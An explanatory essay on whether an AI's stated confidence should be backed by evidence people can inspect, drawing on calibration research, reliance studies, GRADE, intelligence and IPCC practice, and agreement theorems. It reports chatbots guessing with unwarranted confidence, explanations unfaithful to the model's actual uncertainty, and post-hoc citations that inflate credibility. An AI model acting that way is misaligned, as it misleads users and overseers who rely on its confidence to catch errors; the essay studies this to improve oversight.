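# Should an AI's stated confidence be backed by a reason people can inspect?

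## Stated confidence and how people rely on it

An AI system can tell users how likely its answer is to be right. This *stated confidence* may be a percentage, a label such as "high confidence", or a phrase such as "I'm fairly certain". It is meant to help people decide when to accept an answer and when to check or reject it.

Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot how much of a drug to give a small child, and it names a dose in milligrams and adds "85% confident". Taken at face value, that means about 15 in 100 such answers are wrong. This is far too many for a drug dose, so the nurse should look the dose up. But the nurse would presumably also look it up at 70% or 95%, so the figure has made no difference. It could make a difference if the chatbot sometimes gave 99.9% and sometimes 40%, and the nurse had grounds to think that the 99.9% answers really were safer.

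The reply offers no such grounds. The 85% might rest on a dosing table, a long record of similar questions, or very little. Stated confidence with no indication of what it rests on is a *bare score*. The AI could instead attach an *inspectable reason*, meaning identifiable evidence that the nurse or a checker acting for the nurse can examine, such as the relevant page of a drug reference.

### Where the figure comes from

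A language model, the kind of AI behind a chatbot, writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) describes three established ways to get a numerical confidence from such a model.

The most direct way to measure a model's confidence is to read off the probabilities it gave the tokens in its answer. Suppose the model writes the dose as two tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4. Their product is 0.36, but products shrink as answers get longer, so Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, use the geometric mean, which is 0.6 here. A variant called P(True) ignores how the answer is worded. In the version that *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) describes, researchers show the model a question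 and its own response, ask whether the answer is true or false, and take the probability it assigns to "true". Both methods require access to the probabilities, which, as Tao and colleagues point out, commercial providers usually withhold.

Another way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask it the same question many times. If 17 of 20 replies give the same dose, the confidence is 85%. This requires no access to the model's internals, but it takes many times the computation, and replies have to be matched by meaning so that "40 mg" and "forty milligrams" count as one answer. The replies can also agree and still be wrong, since a model that learned a wrong dose in training may repeat it all 20 times.

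Another way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model for one. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* uses a prompt containing a question, a proposed answer, and an instruction to give a number from 0 ("completely unsure") to 100 ("absolutely certain"). The model generates this number as text, just as it generated the dose. This method takes little effort and works with any chatbot, and it probably produced the number the nurse is looking at. Other experiments test whether the stated number matches the model's internal probabilities.

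In practice, researchers mix these methods. For example, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has the model write a confidence beginning "0." and averages over the probabilities of all ten digits that could follow. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026), a benchmark for medical consultation, compares 27 methods: 10 based on token probabilities, 13 on agreement between replies and 4 on asking the model. Sixteen of the 27 need access to the model's internals, so a hospital that rents a closed commercial model could use only the other 11.

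The way a developer computes a confidence score can change it a good deal. Kim and Kang tested five open models on four sets of questions. They kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it when they read the answer's token probabilities. The average score was 0.149 when the answers followed the plain question and 0.732 when they followed the prompt that had originally produced them, although the number of correct answers was the same. An "85%" therefore means little to people who don't know how the developer obtained it and how reliable it has been.

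Words convey confidence even less precisely. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) review the linguistics of expressing doubt and report that people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Numbers can also be misread, though less severely. People treat multiples of five as round, so a listener will usually take "85%" from another person as approximate, but the same figure from a machine can suggest a precision that it lacks.

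### Calibration and discrimination

There are two ways for a confidence score to be good, and a score can have one without the other.

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. A system is perfectly calibrated if, for every level of confidence c that it states,

P(correct | stated confidence c) = c.

A calibrated AI is correct on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, and on 60% of those it gives with 60% confidence. Calibration is a property of a whole record of answers, so nobody can tell from one answer, such as a dose stated with 85% confidence, whether 85% was the right figure.

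The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, researchers sort answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. Suppose a system gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 45 right, then gives 40 answers at 60% confidence and gets 24 right. Its accuracy is 75% in the first bin, a gap of 15 points, and 60% in the second, a gap of zero. The ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0, or 9 points.

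*Discrimination* is how well a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

A system that is right 80% of the time and attaches "80%" to every answer would be perfectly calibrated. Its AUROC would be only 0.5, because right and wrong answers get the same score, so a user couldn't tell which answers to doubt. A second system, also right on 80 questions in 100, might give 75 answers at 96% confidence (72 of them right) and 25 at 32% (8 of them right). It would also be perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC would be about 0.88. A pharmacist with time to check only 25 of the 100 answers could check the second system's 25 low-confidence answers and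 catch 17 of its 20 errors. With the first system, the pharmacist could only pick answers at random and would catch 5 errors on average.

The reverse failure is easier to repair. If a system gives 99% whenever it is right and 97% whenever it is wrong, its discrimination is perfect but its calibration is bad. Anyone with a record of its past answers could work out that 99% means right and 97% means wrong, and relabel the figures. Relabelling can't fix a system that always gives 80%, because its right and wrong answers carry the same figure.

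Some real models also give a nearly constant score. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are correct. Unlike the imaginary system, they are also badly calibrated.

Larger models do better, but in them the confidence score with the higher AUROC can also have the higher ECE. Tao and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini, a smaller commercial model from 2025, on a set of general-knowledge questions called NQ-Open. Its stated percentages had an AUROC of 0.74 and an ECE of 32 points. A score based on how far its repeated answers agreed in meaning had a slightly lower AUROC, 0.71, but an ECE of only 13 points. The stated percentages are therefore slightly better for deciding which answers to check first, but a figure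 that is off by 32 points is close to useless for deciding whether a given answer is safe enough to act on, until someone corrects it.

### Following and overriding

A good confidence score is useless if people respond to it badly. How people respond to a score given without a reason is an empirical question. The standard approach sorts responses into four cases, based on whether the AI was right and whether the person went along with it.

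| | Person follows the AI | Person overrides the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance; also error recovery, if the person's own answer is right |

A nurse who gives a wrong dose because a chatbot supplied it is overrelying on the chatbot, and one who replaces the chatbot's correct dose with another is underrelying on it. *Appropriate reliance* means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

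In the bottom right cell, a person who rejects a wrong dose may still not choose the right one. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, therefore define *error recovery* as the share of cases where the AI was wrong in which the person both rejected its answer and chose the correct one. This differs from overriding only when there are more than two options, because rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question leaves only the right one. They also report agreement with correct AI predictions, the share of the AI's right answers that people accept.

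Agreement and error recovery need to be considered together. If an AI answers six of ten questions correctly, a person who accepts every answer scores six, with 100% agreement and no error recovery. A second person might also score six by accepting four of the right answers and correcting two of the four wrong ones. Their scores are the same, although only the second person is overseeing the AI.

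A serious objection to judging reliance by outcomes is that a good decision can turn out badly. Suppose the chatbot is right 95% of the time on some type of question and the nurse, unaided, is right 60% of the time. With nothing else to go on, the nurse follows the chatbot, and this time it is wrong. By the table's definitions, this is overreliance, even though following the chatbot was clearly the better bet. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definition confuses a person's belief about how likely the AI is to be right with the decision the person then makes. They propose defining the *reliance level* as the share of disagreements between the person and the AI in which the person goes with the AI. They then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and makes the best choice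 it allows.

The table doesn't show one kind of failure, in which a person follows the AI about as often as it is right, but on the wrong occasions. Imagine 100 disagreements in which the AI is right 70 times and the person the other 30. Someone who follows the AI in 70 of them, chosen at random, will be right in 58 (49 by following and 9 by overriding). Always following the AI would have made them right in 70. Guo and colleagues call the resulting shortfall discrimination loss, and separate it from the loss that comes from following too often or too seldom. A confidence signal with good discrimination should reduce this particular loss, and so should a reason that exposes a bad answer.

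The outcome-based terms are still the usual ones, and the cases they describe are easy to count, so they are the natural way to compare experiments. They describe a pattern over many decisions but are a poor way to judge any single decision.

### How often models guess

This would matter less if AI systems declined to answer whenever they didn't know the answer, but many don't. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs a benchmark of factual recall across fields that include health and law, and publishes what it calls a hallucination rate. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines this rate as the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate measures how often a model guesses when it does not know. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026) reports a rate of 59%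 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

Leading models differ widely on this. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 50%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Gemini 4 Argon at 4%.

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, though it is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% of the questions right and answered 11% of the remaining 42% wrongly, which is about 5 wrong answers per hundred questions. For Claude Opus 5.5, the firm's net score of 48 (right answers minus wrong ones, per hundred questions) implies roughly 65 right and 17 wrong. Opus therefore answers more of the questions correctly, but an answer from it is about three times as likely to be wrong (around one in five, compared with one in fourteen for Gemini).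 The benchmark leaves out questions that most models find easy, so error rates in everyday use are presumably lower.

A wrong answer may also show no sign of doubt. Ulmer and colleagues cite a March 2025 test in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* gave chatbots snippets of news articles to identify. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, used hedges such as "it's possible" in 7.5% of its responses, and never declined to answer. Today's models are much stronger, but the nurse still has trouble telling a guess from a well-founded answer when both come in the same tone or with the same 85% confidence. Do people oversee AI systems better when they can check the evidence behind a stated confidence than when they see only a score?

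## What counts as an inspectable reason for confidence

A reason to believe an answer is not always a reason to be 60% or 95% sure of it. The difference shows up when the evidence conflicts. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot whether probiotics shorten the diarrhoea that children often get from antibiotics. The chatbot replies "Yes, but my confidence is low", and adds that in five studies of 897 children, diarrhoea lasted 0.6 days less on average with probiotics. The figures come from *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024), which uses them to show how Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research, rates evidence. They are a reason to answer "yes", but they don't explain why the chatbot's confidence is low, and if anything, 897 children would seem to justify high confidence.

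The reviewers had other reasons for doubt. The studies' results differed widely, and the reviewers couldn't explain why. About 79% of the variation came from something other than chance. The data were also compatible with a benefit of only 0.02 days, or about half an hour.

A *verdict explanation* gives evidence for the AI's answer, such as the average of 0.6 days. An *uncertainty explanation* gives the evidence that raises or lowers the AI's confidence, such as the disagreement between the studies. When all the evidence points one way, the same text can be both. For example, a dosing table that lists the nurse's dose supports both the dose and high confidence in it.

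Software that checks factual claims has mostly either explained its verdicts or given bare confidence scores. In *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025) argue that human fact-checkers need to know which pieces of evidence conflict so they know where to look next. Their system, CLUE, gives a language model a claim and two or three passages of evidence. It computes an uncertainty score that is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over "supports", "refutes" and "neutral". It then uses the model's attention weights (internal numbers that govern how strongly one word affects the processing of another) to find the pairs of phrases that mattered most to the verdict. Another model labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated, and the original model writes an explanation based on the top three pairs.

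### Four conditions

An uncertainty explanation can still be empty. It counts as an inspectable reason if it meets four conditions:

1. *Access.* The reader, or a checker acting for the reader, can get at the evidence.
2. *Sensitivity.* The evidence would tend to look different if the answer were wrong.
3. *Dependence.* Changing the evidence would change the stated confidence.
4. *Low checking cost.* Verifying the evidence takes less time and effort than doing the task again.

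People can have different degrees of access to an AI's reasons. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, calls a reason legible if an outsider can read it, contestable if it comes with a statement of what would overturn it, and verifiable if someone can check it against what the AI actually does. Lumbroso had AI systems write a mobile app in a programming language he didn't know. He could verify their reasons about the app's purpose by trying it out, but he could only read and question their reasons about the code. Verifying those would have taken a programmer, which is why the condition allows someone else to check on the reader's behalf.

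Evidence is worth inspecting if it is sensitive, meaning that the AI would be unlikely to find it if its answer were wrong. Suppose 80 of every 100 drug doses that a chatbot states are right, and it can find a supporting web page for 95% of the right doses and 90% of the wrong ones. Then 76 right doses and 18 wrong ones come with a page, so seeing a page raises the chance that a dose is right from 80% to only 81%. If the chatbot could find a page for just 5% of the wrong doses, seeing one would raise the chance to 99%.

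In Lumbroso's example, a programming agent must choose between two versions of a file. It reports that it kept the newer one because the older one still referred to a part of the program that no longer existed. A reviewer can check that reason, which would have been false if the older version had been the right one. The agent might have made the reason up, but a check could reveal that. If the agent had reported only "I kept the better version", the reviewer would have had nothing to check.

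A reason can be sensitive to the facts without the AI's confidence depending on it. For example, a page from a drug reference may be excellent evidence about a dose even if the chatbot would have stated 85% confidence without it. Dependence is one part of *faithfulness*, the degree to which a stated reason reflects what produced the answer or the confidence.

Sun and colleagues measured this by inserting a random adjective or adverb into the input, recording how much the model's uncertainty changed, and noting whether the explanation mentioned the new word. Faithful explanations should more often mention the words that changed the uncertainty a lot. When the researchers simply prompted three open models to point out the conflicting or supporting phrases behind their uncertainty, the correlation between a word's effect and its being mentioned was slightly negative on both sets of claims, between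 −0.03 and −0.13, so the models were a little more likely to mention words that hardly mattered. CLUE raised the correlation, but only to 0.102 for one of the models on its better dataset. A fluent account of why a model is unsure may therefore have very little to do with its uncertainty.

A reason has to take little time and effort to check, because a nurse who asks a chatbot for a dose could always look it up instead. Looking it up is quicker than reading three pharmacology papers to verify the chatbot's reason. By contrast, a machine-checked mathematical proof may run to millions of lines, but a computer can verify it without anyone reading it.

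### Four hard cases

The conditions are easier to judge on cases where intuition pulls both ways.

| What comes with the confidence | Access | Sensitivity | Dependence | Low checking cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "90%, because this is well established" | No | No | Can't tell | No |
| A weather forecaster's excellent record, with no stated reasons | Yes | Not for today's forecast | No | Yes |
| A real citation added after the AI chose its answer | Yes | Depends on the search | No | Yes |
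| Three similar past cases with their outcomes | If the user may see the records | If the AI picked them by similarity alone | If the AI computed its confidence from them | Usually |

An AI that says "90%, because this is well established" hasn't given a reason that readers can inspect. It could say the same about a wrong answer, and readers could only check the claim by researching the question themselves. If the AI named the textbook and page that establish the answer, readers could check that source instead.

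The forecaster is a harder case. Suppose her record shows that she is well calibrated. Anyone can easily check that record, and it is a very good reason to trust her forecasts in general. But the record is the same whether today's forecast will turn out right or wrong, so it can't help anyone spot a bad one. By the four conditions, she gives a bare score. That score may still be good, and someone deciding whether to take an umbrella probably needs nothing more. An AI with a record like hers is the best case for the view that a well-tested score needs no reason attached.

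When an AI looks up a citation after settling on its answer, how strongly the citation supports the answer depends on how the AI searched. If it searched for anything that agreed, the citation is weak evidence, because the web is large enough to hold a page agreeing with almost anything. If it searched one trusted drug reference and would have reported a mismatch, the citation is strong evidence. In both cases, the AI had settled on its 85% before it found the page. A nurse who reads the page and finds the right dose for the child's weight should therefore be more confident in the answer, but she has learned nothing about whether the chatbot's 85% is reliable.

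Three past cases can be good evidence of an AI's accuracy, but they give only a rough estimate. An AI with 90% accuracy on such cases would get all three right about 73% of the time, and one with 50% accuracy would do so 12.5% of the time. Three successes therefore favour 90% over 50% by about six to one. They do little to distinguish 90% from 80%, since an AI with 80% accuracy would also get all three right 51% of the time. Their value as evidence also depends on how the AI chose the cases. If it looked for past successes, it would have found three whether or not today's answer was right.

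### How institutions attach a basis to confidence

Intelligence analysts, climate scientists and medical reviewers had to tell busy readers how sure they were long before chatbots did, and in each field an institution has written rules for doing so.

US intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). Its current text is *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, follows the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). Both documents tie words to probabilities, but the probabilities differ.

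| ICD 203 term | Probability | IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
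| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |

An intelligence analyst would call an event with a 60% chance "likely", while a climate scientist would call it "about as likely as not". The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so anything "very likely" is "likely" too.

Both institutions want more than a probability. Under ICD 203, analysts must explain the basis for their uncertainty, including gaps in their knowledge and the age and amount of their information. Where appropriate, they should also name indicators that would change how uncertain they are. This comes close to the dependence condition, since analysts commit in advance to what would change their confidence. They may also give a "confidence level", such as "high confidence", to describe how good the basis for their judgment is. They must not put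 it in the same sentence as a likelihood, because readers confuse the two.

The rule about separate sentences followed years of confusion over what confidence levels meant. In 2002, a US intelligence estimate judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes, without making clear what "high confidence" meant. Congress responded to the failure over Iraq, and to the September 11 attacks, by requiring reviews of how well analysts expressed uncertainty, and the first version of ICD 203 followed in 2007. That version never defined the confidence levels, according to a 2019 paper from the US National Intelligence University that the government later released (NIU 2024). When judging confidence, all the agencies gave most weight to the quality of their sources, but some also counted assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Many analysts seemed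 to default to "moderate". The 2015 revision doesn't define the levels either, and the confusion continued. Requiring analysts to explain the basis for their confidence is evidently not enough when analysts don't agree on what the levels mean.

The IPCC gives its authors guidance on how to choose a confidence level based on evidence. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. Together these ratings suggest one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high". There is no formula, and two teams could give the same combination different levels. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report those two ratings and give no confidence level. Mastrandrea and colleagues, who wrote the guidance, also ask for a "traceable account", a passage in the chapter that describes the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence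 and how far it agrees. A reader who doubts a "medium confidence" rating can read that passage to see what the authors weighed.

Few readers of a summary will look up the evidence behind a confidence label. Future Earth's *Medium confusion*, a commentary on an IPCC summary for policymakers, argues that a tag such as "(high confidence)" after a general statement reads like "we think that". The evidence is in another document, so for a minister who has only the summary, the label comes with no more explanation than the chatbot's 85%. *Confident, likely, or both?*, a study of three later IPCC reports, notes that critics had found the panel's fifth assessment inconsistent in applying the rules.

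GRADE, the system that Cochrane and more than 100 other organisations use to rate medical evidence, ties the label most closely to its reasons. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* explains its four levels of certainty in plain terms. "High" means that the reviewers have a lot of confidence that the true effect is similar to the estimate, and "moderate" means that the true effect is probably close to it. "Low" means that the true effect might be markedly different from the estimate, and "very low" means that it probably is.

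Evidence from randomised trials starts with a rating of "high", and evidence from observational studies usually starts at "low". Reviewers then take off one or two levels for each of five problems: study flaws that could bias the results, results that disagree, evidence that is only indirectly about the question, imprecise estimates, and signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished. They can add levels if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the remaining biases would have hidden it. Cochrane requires reviewers to justify and document every rating.

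*Compression stockings for preventing deep vein thrombosis in airline passengers* (2021) illustrates this. The review pools randomised trials of whether tight stockings protect people on long flights. The reasons below come from a worked example by Schünemann and colleagues, based on an earlier edition of the review.

| Outcome | Result | Certainty | Reason for rating down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptomless clots in deep veins | 3 people with stockings, 47 without | High | None |
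| Clots in surface veins | 4 people with stockings, 12 without | Moderate | The data don't rule out a small increase |
| Leg swelling, on a scale from 0 to 10 | 4.7 points lower with stockings | Low | Nobody had validated the scale, and the measurement wasn't blinded |

The swelling result is the most statistically precise of the three. Its 95% interval runs only from 4.5 to 4.9 points, so a statistical program would calculate a probability very near 100% that stockings reduce swelling. The reviewers nonetheless lowered their rating two levels from "high", one for an unvalidated measure and one for the lack of blinding. If the people judging the swelling knew who had worn stockings, they might have reported a large and consistent improvement where there was none.

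This rating meets the four conditions about as well as anything does. Readers can look up the trials. The missing blinding is relevant to whether the finding could be wrong. The rules connect the reason to the rating, so a blinded trial with a validated scale would have earned a higher rating. Reading the footnote takes seconds, while redoing the review would take months.

GRADE ratings still depend on judgement, and BMJ Best Practice accepts that two people could reasonably rate the same evidence differently. But if one rates it "low" and the other "moderate", they can find out that they disagree about, say, the blinding, and argue about that.

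### What decision-makers do with the basis

In an invented example, the NIU paper treats "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow" as plausible with moderate confidence, but calls it nonsensical to say with low confidence that Sylvania *almost certainly* will invade. Friedman and Zeckhauser's *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* recounts a real briefing that more or less used the second combination. In 2007, CIA director Michael Hayden briefed President George W. Bush on a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria. Hayden was sure that the reactor was part of a weapons programme, but he gave that judgement "with low confidence" because analysts couldn't find the programme's other parts. Bush decided not to strike.

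Hayden's briefing makes sense if probability and confidence measure different things. For Friedman and Zeckhauser, probability is the chance that a statement is true, and confidence is how far analysts believe they have a sound basis for estimating that chance. An analyst might put a candidate's chances at 50% after a rigorous study of a close race, or because she knows nothing about it. They split confidence into three parts:

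- *Reliability of the evidence*: how far the estimate rests on facts about this case and not on prior assumptions.
- *Range of reasonable opinion*: how widely well-informed people could differ.
- *Responsiveness to new information*: how much the estimate might change with further study.

The researchers then tested whether decision-makers care about these differences. In 2016, 223 national security professionals at the US National War College each read three scenarios: a hostage rescue, a drone strike and travel restrictions. In the rescue scenario, analysts put the chance that the hostages were in a certain compound at either 60% or 75%. The researchers also randomly varied whether the analysts had little or much reliable evidence, whether they disagreed with each other, and whether more investigation could change their view. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether to approve the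 plan, whether to gather more information, whether acting was ethically problematic and whether it would be hard to defend in public.

Each of the four pieces of information affected at least two of the four ratings. Probability, disagreement and responsiveness all had statistically significant effects on support for the plan, and reliability fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). The officials also combined the information sensibly. Disagreement among the analysts made them much more likely to favour waiting when further study was unlikely to change the estimate (5.01, compared with 4.31 when the analysts agreed), but made little difference when further study could change it (5.32 compared with 5.19).

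A second experiment tested whether untrained people could supply such ratings. A thousand online participants each made ten political forecasts and rated all three parts of their confidence from 1 to 5. They gave the same rating to all three only 17% of the time, and the differences followed a pattern. For example, when forecasting whether Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 election, they tended to say they had plenty of reliable evidence and were unlikely to change their minds, but that reasonable people could disagree.

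These results are good evidence that a single number omits things decision-makers want to know, but much weaker evidence that knowing those things improves decisions. The scenarios had no right answer, so we can't tell whether an official was right to back the raid because the analysts agreed. The officials also read a one-line summary of the basis, such as "little reliable evidence", which a chatbot could also write, and they couldn't inspect the evidence itself.

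### The argument in six premises

The case for requiring an AI to back its confidence with an inspectable reason can now be stated in full:

1. Good oversight means relying on the AI more when it is more likely to be right in the case at hand.
2. A bare score omits information that people need to do this.
3. Evidence tied to the score supplies that information.
4. People inspect the evidence and use it well.
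5. The evidence shown is what the confidence depends on.
6. The benefit exceeds the cost, and no cheaper safeguard does as well.

The argument fails if any of premises 2 to 6 is false. Someone who thinks each of those five premises has an 80% chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should think there is only a 33% chance that all five are true. Even if the argument fails, there could be other grounds for demanding reasons, such as a legal right to an explanation, but they would not be grounds for expecting better oversight.

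Premise 1 needs little defence because it nearly restates the definition of appropriate reliance. It leaves open how much checking each level of confidence deserves. A nurse might check every dose for which an AI's confidence is below 99.9%, but trust a chatbot's spelling at 80%.

Decision theory raises an objection to premise 2. If 85% is the right probability given all the evidence, its source makes no difference to a person who must act at once. Friedman and Zeckhauser acknowledge that in the classical theory, only the probability and the stakes matter to the choice. But the nurse rarely has to act at once, and she rarely knows only what the chatbot knows. She can look further, and she may know that the child has kidney disease. If she can't see whether the chatbot took that into account, she can't tell whether to adjust its 85%. Information theory can partly answer how much a single figure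 leaves out and how much of that evidence can restore (premise 3). But premise 3 also fails whenever the evidence is real but irrelevant, such as a dosing table for adults when the patient is a child.

Premise 4 is a claim about human behaviour that institutions tend to assume. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, cites the scholar Ben Green's argument that policies requiring human oversight often assume reviewers have abilities that nobody has shown they have. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) provides some encouraging evidence from an experiment in which people answered questions with AI help. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%, while the AI's confidence only weakly predicted whether people switched. But a reviewer who glances at a citation and feels reassured has not inspected anything, and could end up worse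 off than with the stated confidence alone.

If premise 5 fails, there may still be a case for showing evidence, but not as backing for the confidence. For example, the citation added afterwards can help the nurse judge the dose, but the 85% beside it still has no inspectable reason behind it, and the citation may make that figure seem more credible than it should.

Whether Premise 6 holds depends on how serious the errors are and what other checks are available. If a check takes one minute and one answer in 100 is wrong, nurses spend 100 minutes for each error they could catch, or 200 for each one they do catch if they miss half. That much time is worth spending to catch a tenfold overdose of morphine, but not a misspelt street name. Even for morphine, a hospital might do better to have software, instead of a nurse, compare every dose with a table of safe limits.

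## What a number leaves out and evidence supplies

According to premise 2, a bare score omits information people need, and according to premise 3, evidence supplies it. We can test both premises by imagining an AI and a person who reason perfectly, and working out what they lose by exchanging only numbers. If they lose nothing, the only argument for evidence is that real people reason imperfectly.

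### Two coins

Someone tosses two fair coins. The AI sees one, a person sees the other, and they want to know whether the coins match. The AI sees heads. The other coin is equally likely to be heads or tails, so the AI says there is a 50% chance of a match. The person reasons the same way and also says 50%. Each would have said 50% whatever their own coin showed, so neither learns anything from the other's number. But if the AI says its coin was heads, the person knows for certain whether the coins match.

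Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, use the same example, with random bits instead of coins. They call such pieces of information *complements*, because each is worth little without the other. They measure a piece of information's worth by how much it reduces expected squared error. Learning the AI's coin doesn't reduce the error for someone who hasn't seen the other coin, but for someone who has, it removes the entire 0.25 error of a 50% guess. Matching blood for a transfusion is a bit like this, since knowing the donor's type is little help in judging whether the match is safe until someone also knows the patient's.

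Tests of an AI on its own can't measure this kind of value. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that benchmark scores measure the value of an AI's output alone, whereas a person using an AI needs to know its value when combined with their own information.

The coins also show the limits of a theorem about agreement. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) considers two people who start with the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before either sees any evidence. If their updated probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if they rest on different evidence. *Common knowledge* means that both people know the figures, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. Telling each other the figures is enough to make them common knowledge if the two people trust each other. The theorem doesn't guarantee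 accuracy, and the two coin-watchers, who meet all its conditions, agree on a useless 50%.

In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) showed that two people who share a common prior, and who could each have observed only a finite number of things, will eventually agree if they take turns stating and revising their probabilities. This can take a while, and the conversation may look pointless until the end. Their *Rational Dialogues* (2023) gives an example in which both speakers keep saying 25%, four times in all, and then both jump to 75%. Each repetition rules out observations that would have made the speaker certain, so they are learning even though the number doesn't change.

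The 1982 paper also contains the best objection to the coin example. Exchanging probabilities nearly always leads people to the figure they would reach by sharing their evidence, and a tiny change to the set-up usually removes the exceptions. Suppose each coin lands heads 51% of the time. An AI that sees heads now says 51%, and one that sees tails says 49%. The person can tell from the number which side the AI saw, and so work out the answer. A review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* on the forum LessWrong makes the same point with slightly unfair dice.

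The number works as a code here, which the person can read only if they know the exact bias of the coins and the AI reports its exact probability. If the AI rounds to the nearest 5%, it will report 50% either way. The nurse has no way to decode the chatbot's 85%. As the LessWrong reviewer notes, hearing that someone is now at 70% often doesn't tell you what they must have seen.

### Shared evidence

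Suppose an AI and a person both start at even odds on a claim, look into it separately, and each arrive at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If their evidence is independent, the odds multiply to 16 to 1, or about 94%. If they both read the same report, it counts only once, and the right figure is still 80%. They exchange the same numbers in both cases, so they need to compare their evidence to know which figure is right.

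A person who thinks the evidence is equally likely to be shared or independent should settle on about 86%. That is the best estimate from the numbers alone, but it is too high if the evidence is shared and too low if it is independent. If the person needs 90% confidence to act, they will hold back in both cases, although they should go ahead if the evidence is independent. The AI could show which case applies by naming the report.

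Aumann ended his paper with a related puzzle. Two people toss a coin of unknown bias, and every bias is equally likely at the start. The chance of heads on the next toss is 2/3 after one toss that lands heads, and also 2/3 after four tosses with three heads. Someone who hears "2/3" without knowing the number of tosses can't tell how much weight to give it.

The difference can be large. Suppose the person has seen one head and three tails, which gives 1/3, and the AI says 2/3.

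| What the AI saw | AI's figure | Right figure after pooling the tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 head in 1 toss | 2/3 | 43% |
| 3 heads in 4 tosses | 2/3 | 50% |
| 39 heads in 58 tosses | 2/3 | 64% |

Given the same number, the person should expect tails in the top row and heads in the bottom one. In Friedman and Zeckhauser's terms, the three estimates have the same probability but differ in how responsive they are to new information. Aumann's theorem still applies, so perfect reasoners would reach agreement by exchanging revised figures. But each would need a view of how many tosses the other was likely to have seen, and people rarely have a view of how much evidence a chatbot has.

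### When exchanging numbers is enough

Exchanging numbers works better when the two parties' information overlaps. Frongillo and colleagues call pieces of information *substitutes* if each is worth less to someone who already has the other. They assume two honest, perfectly rational people with a common prior, whose information remains substitutable however much the conversation narrows down what each might have seen. Under these conditions, when the two people nearly agree, their beliefs are also close to what they would be if they pooled all their information.

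The guarantee is weak in practice. Let ε be a quarter of the average squared gap between their figures. The expected squared distance from the pooled estimate is then at most 10ε<sup>1/3</sup>. To guarantee a typical error of no more than 10 percentage points, ε must be at most a billionth, which means their figures must typically differ by less than 0.01 of a percentage point. This is a worst case, and most pairs would presumably do much better, but the theorem gives two people who both say "about 80%" little assurance that the pooled estimate is also near 80%.

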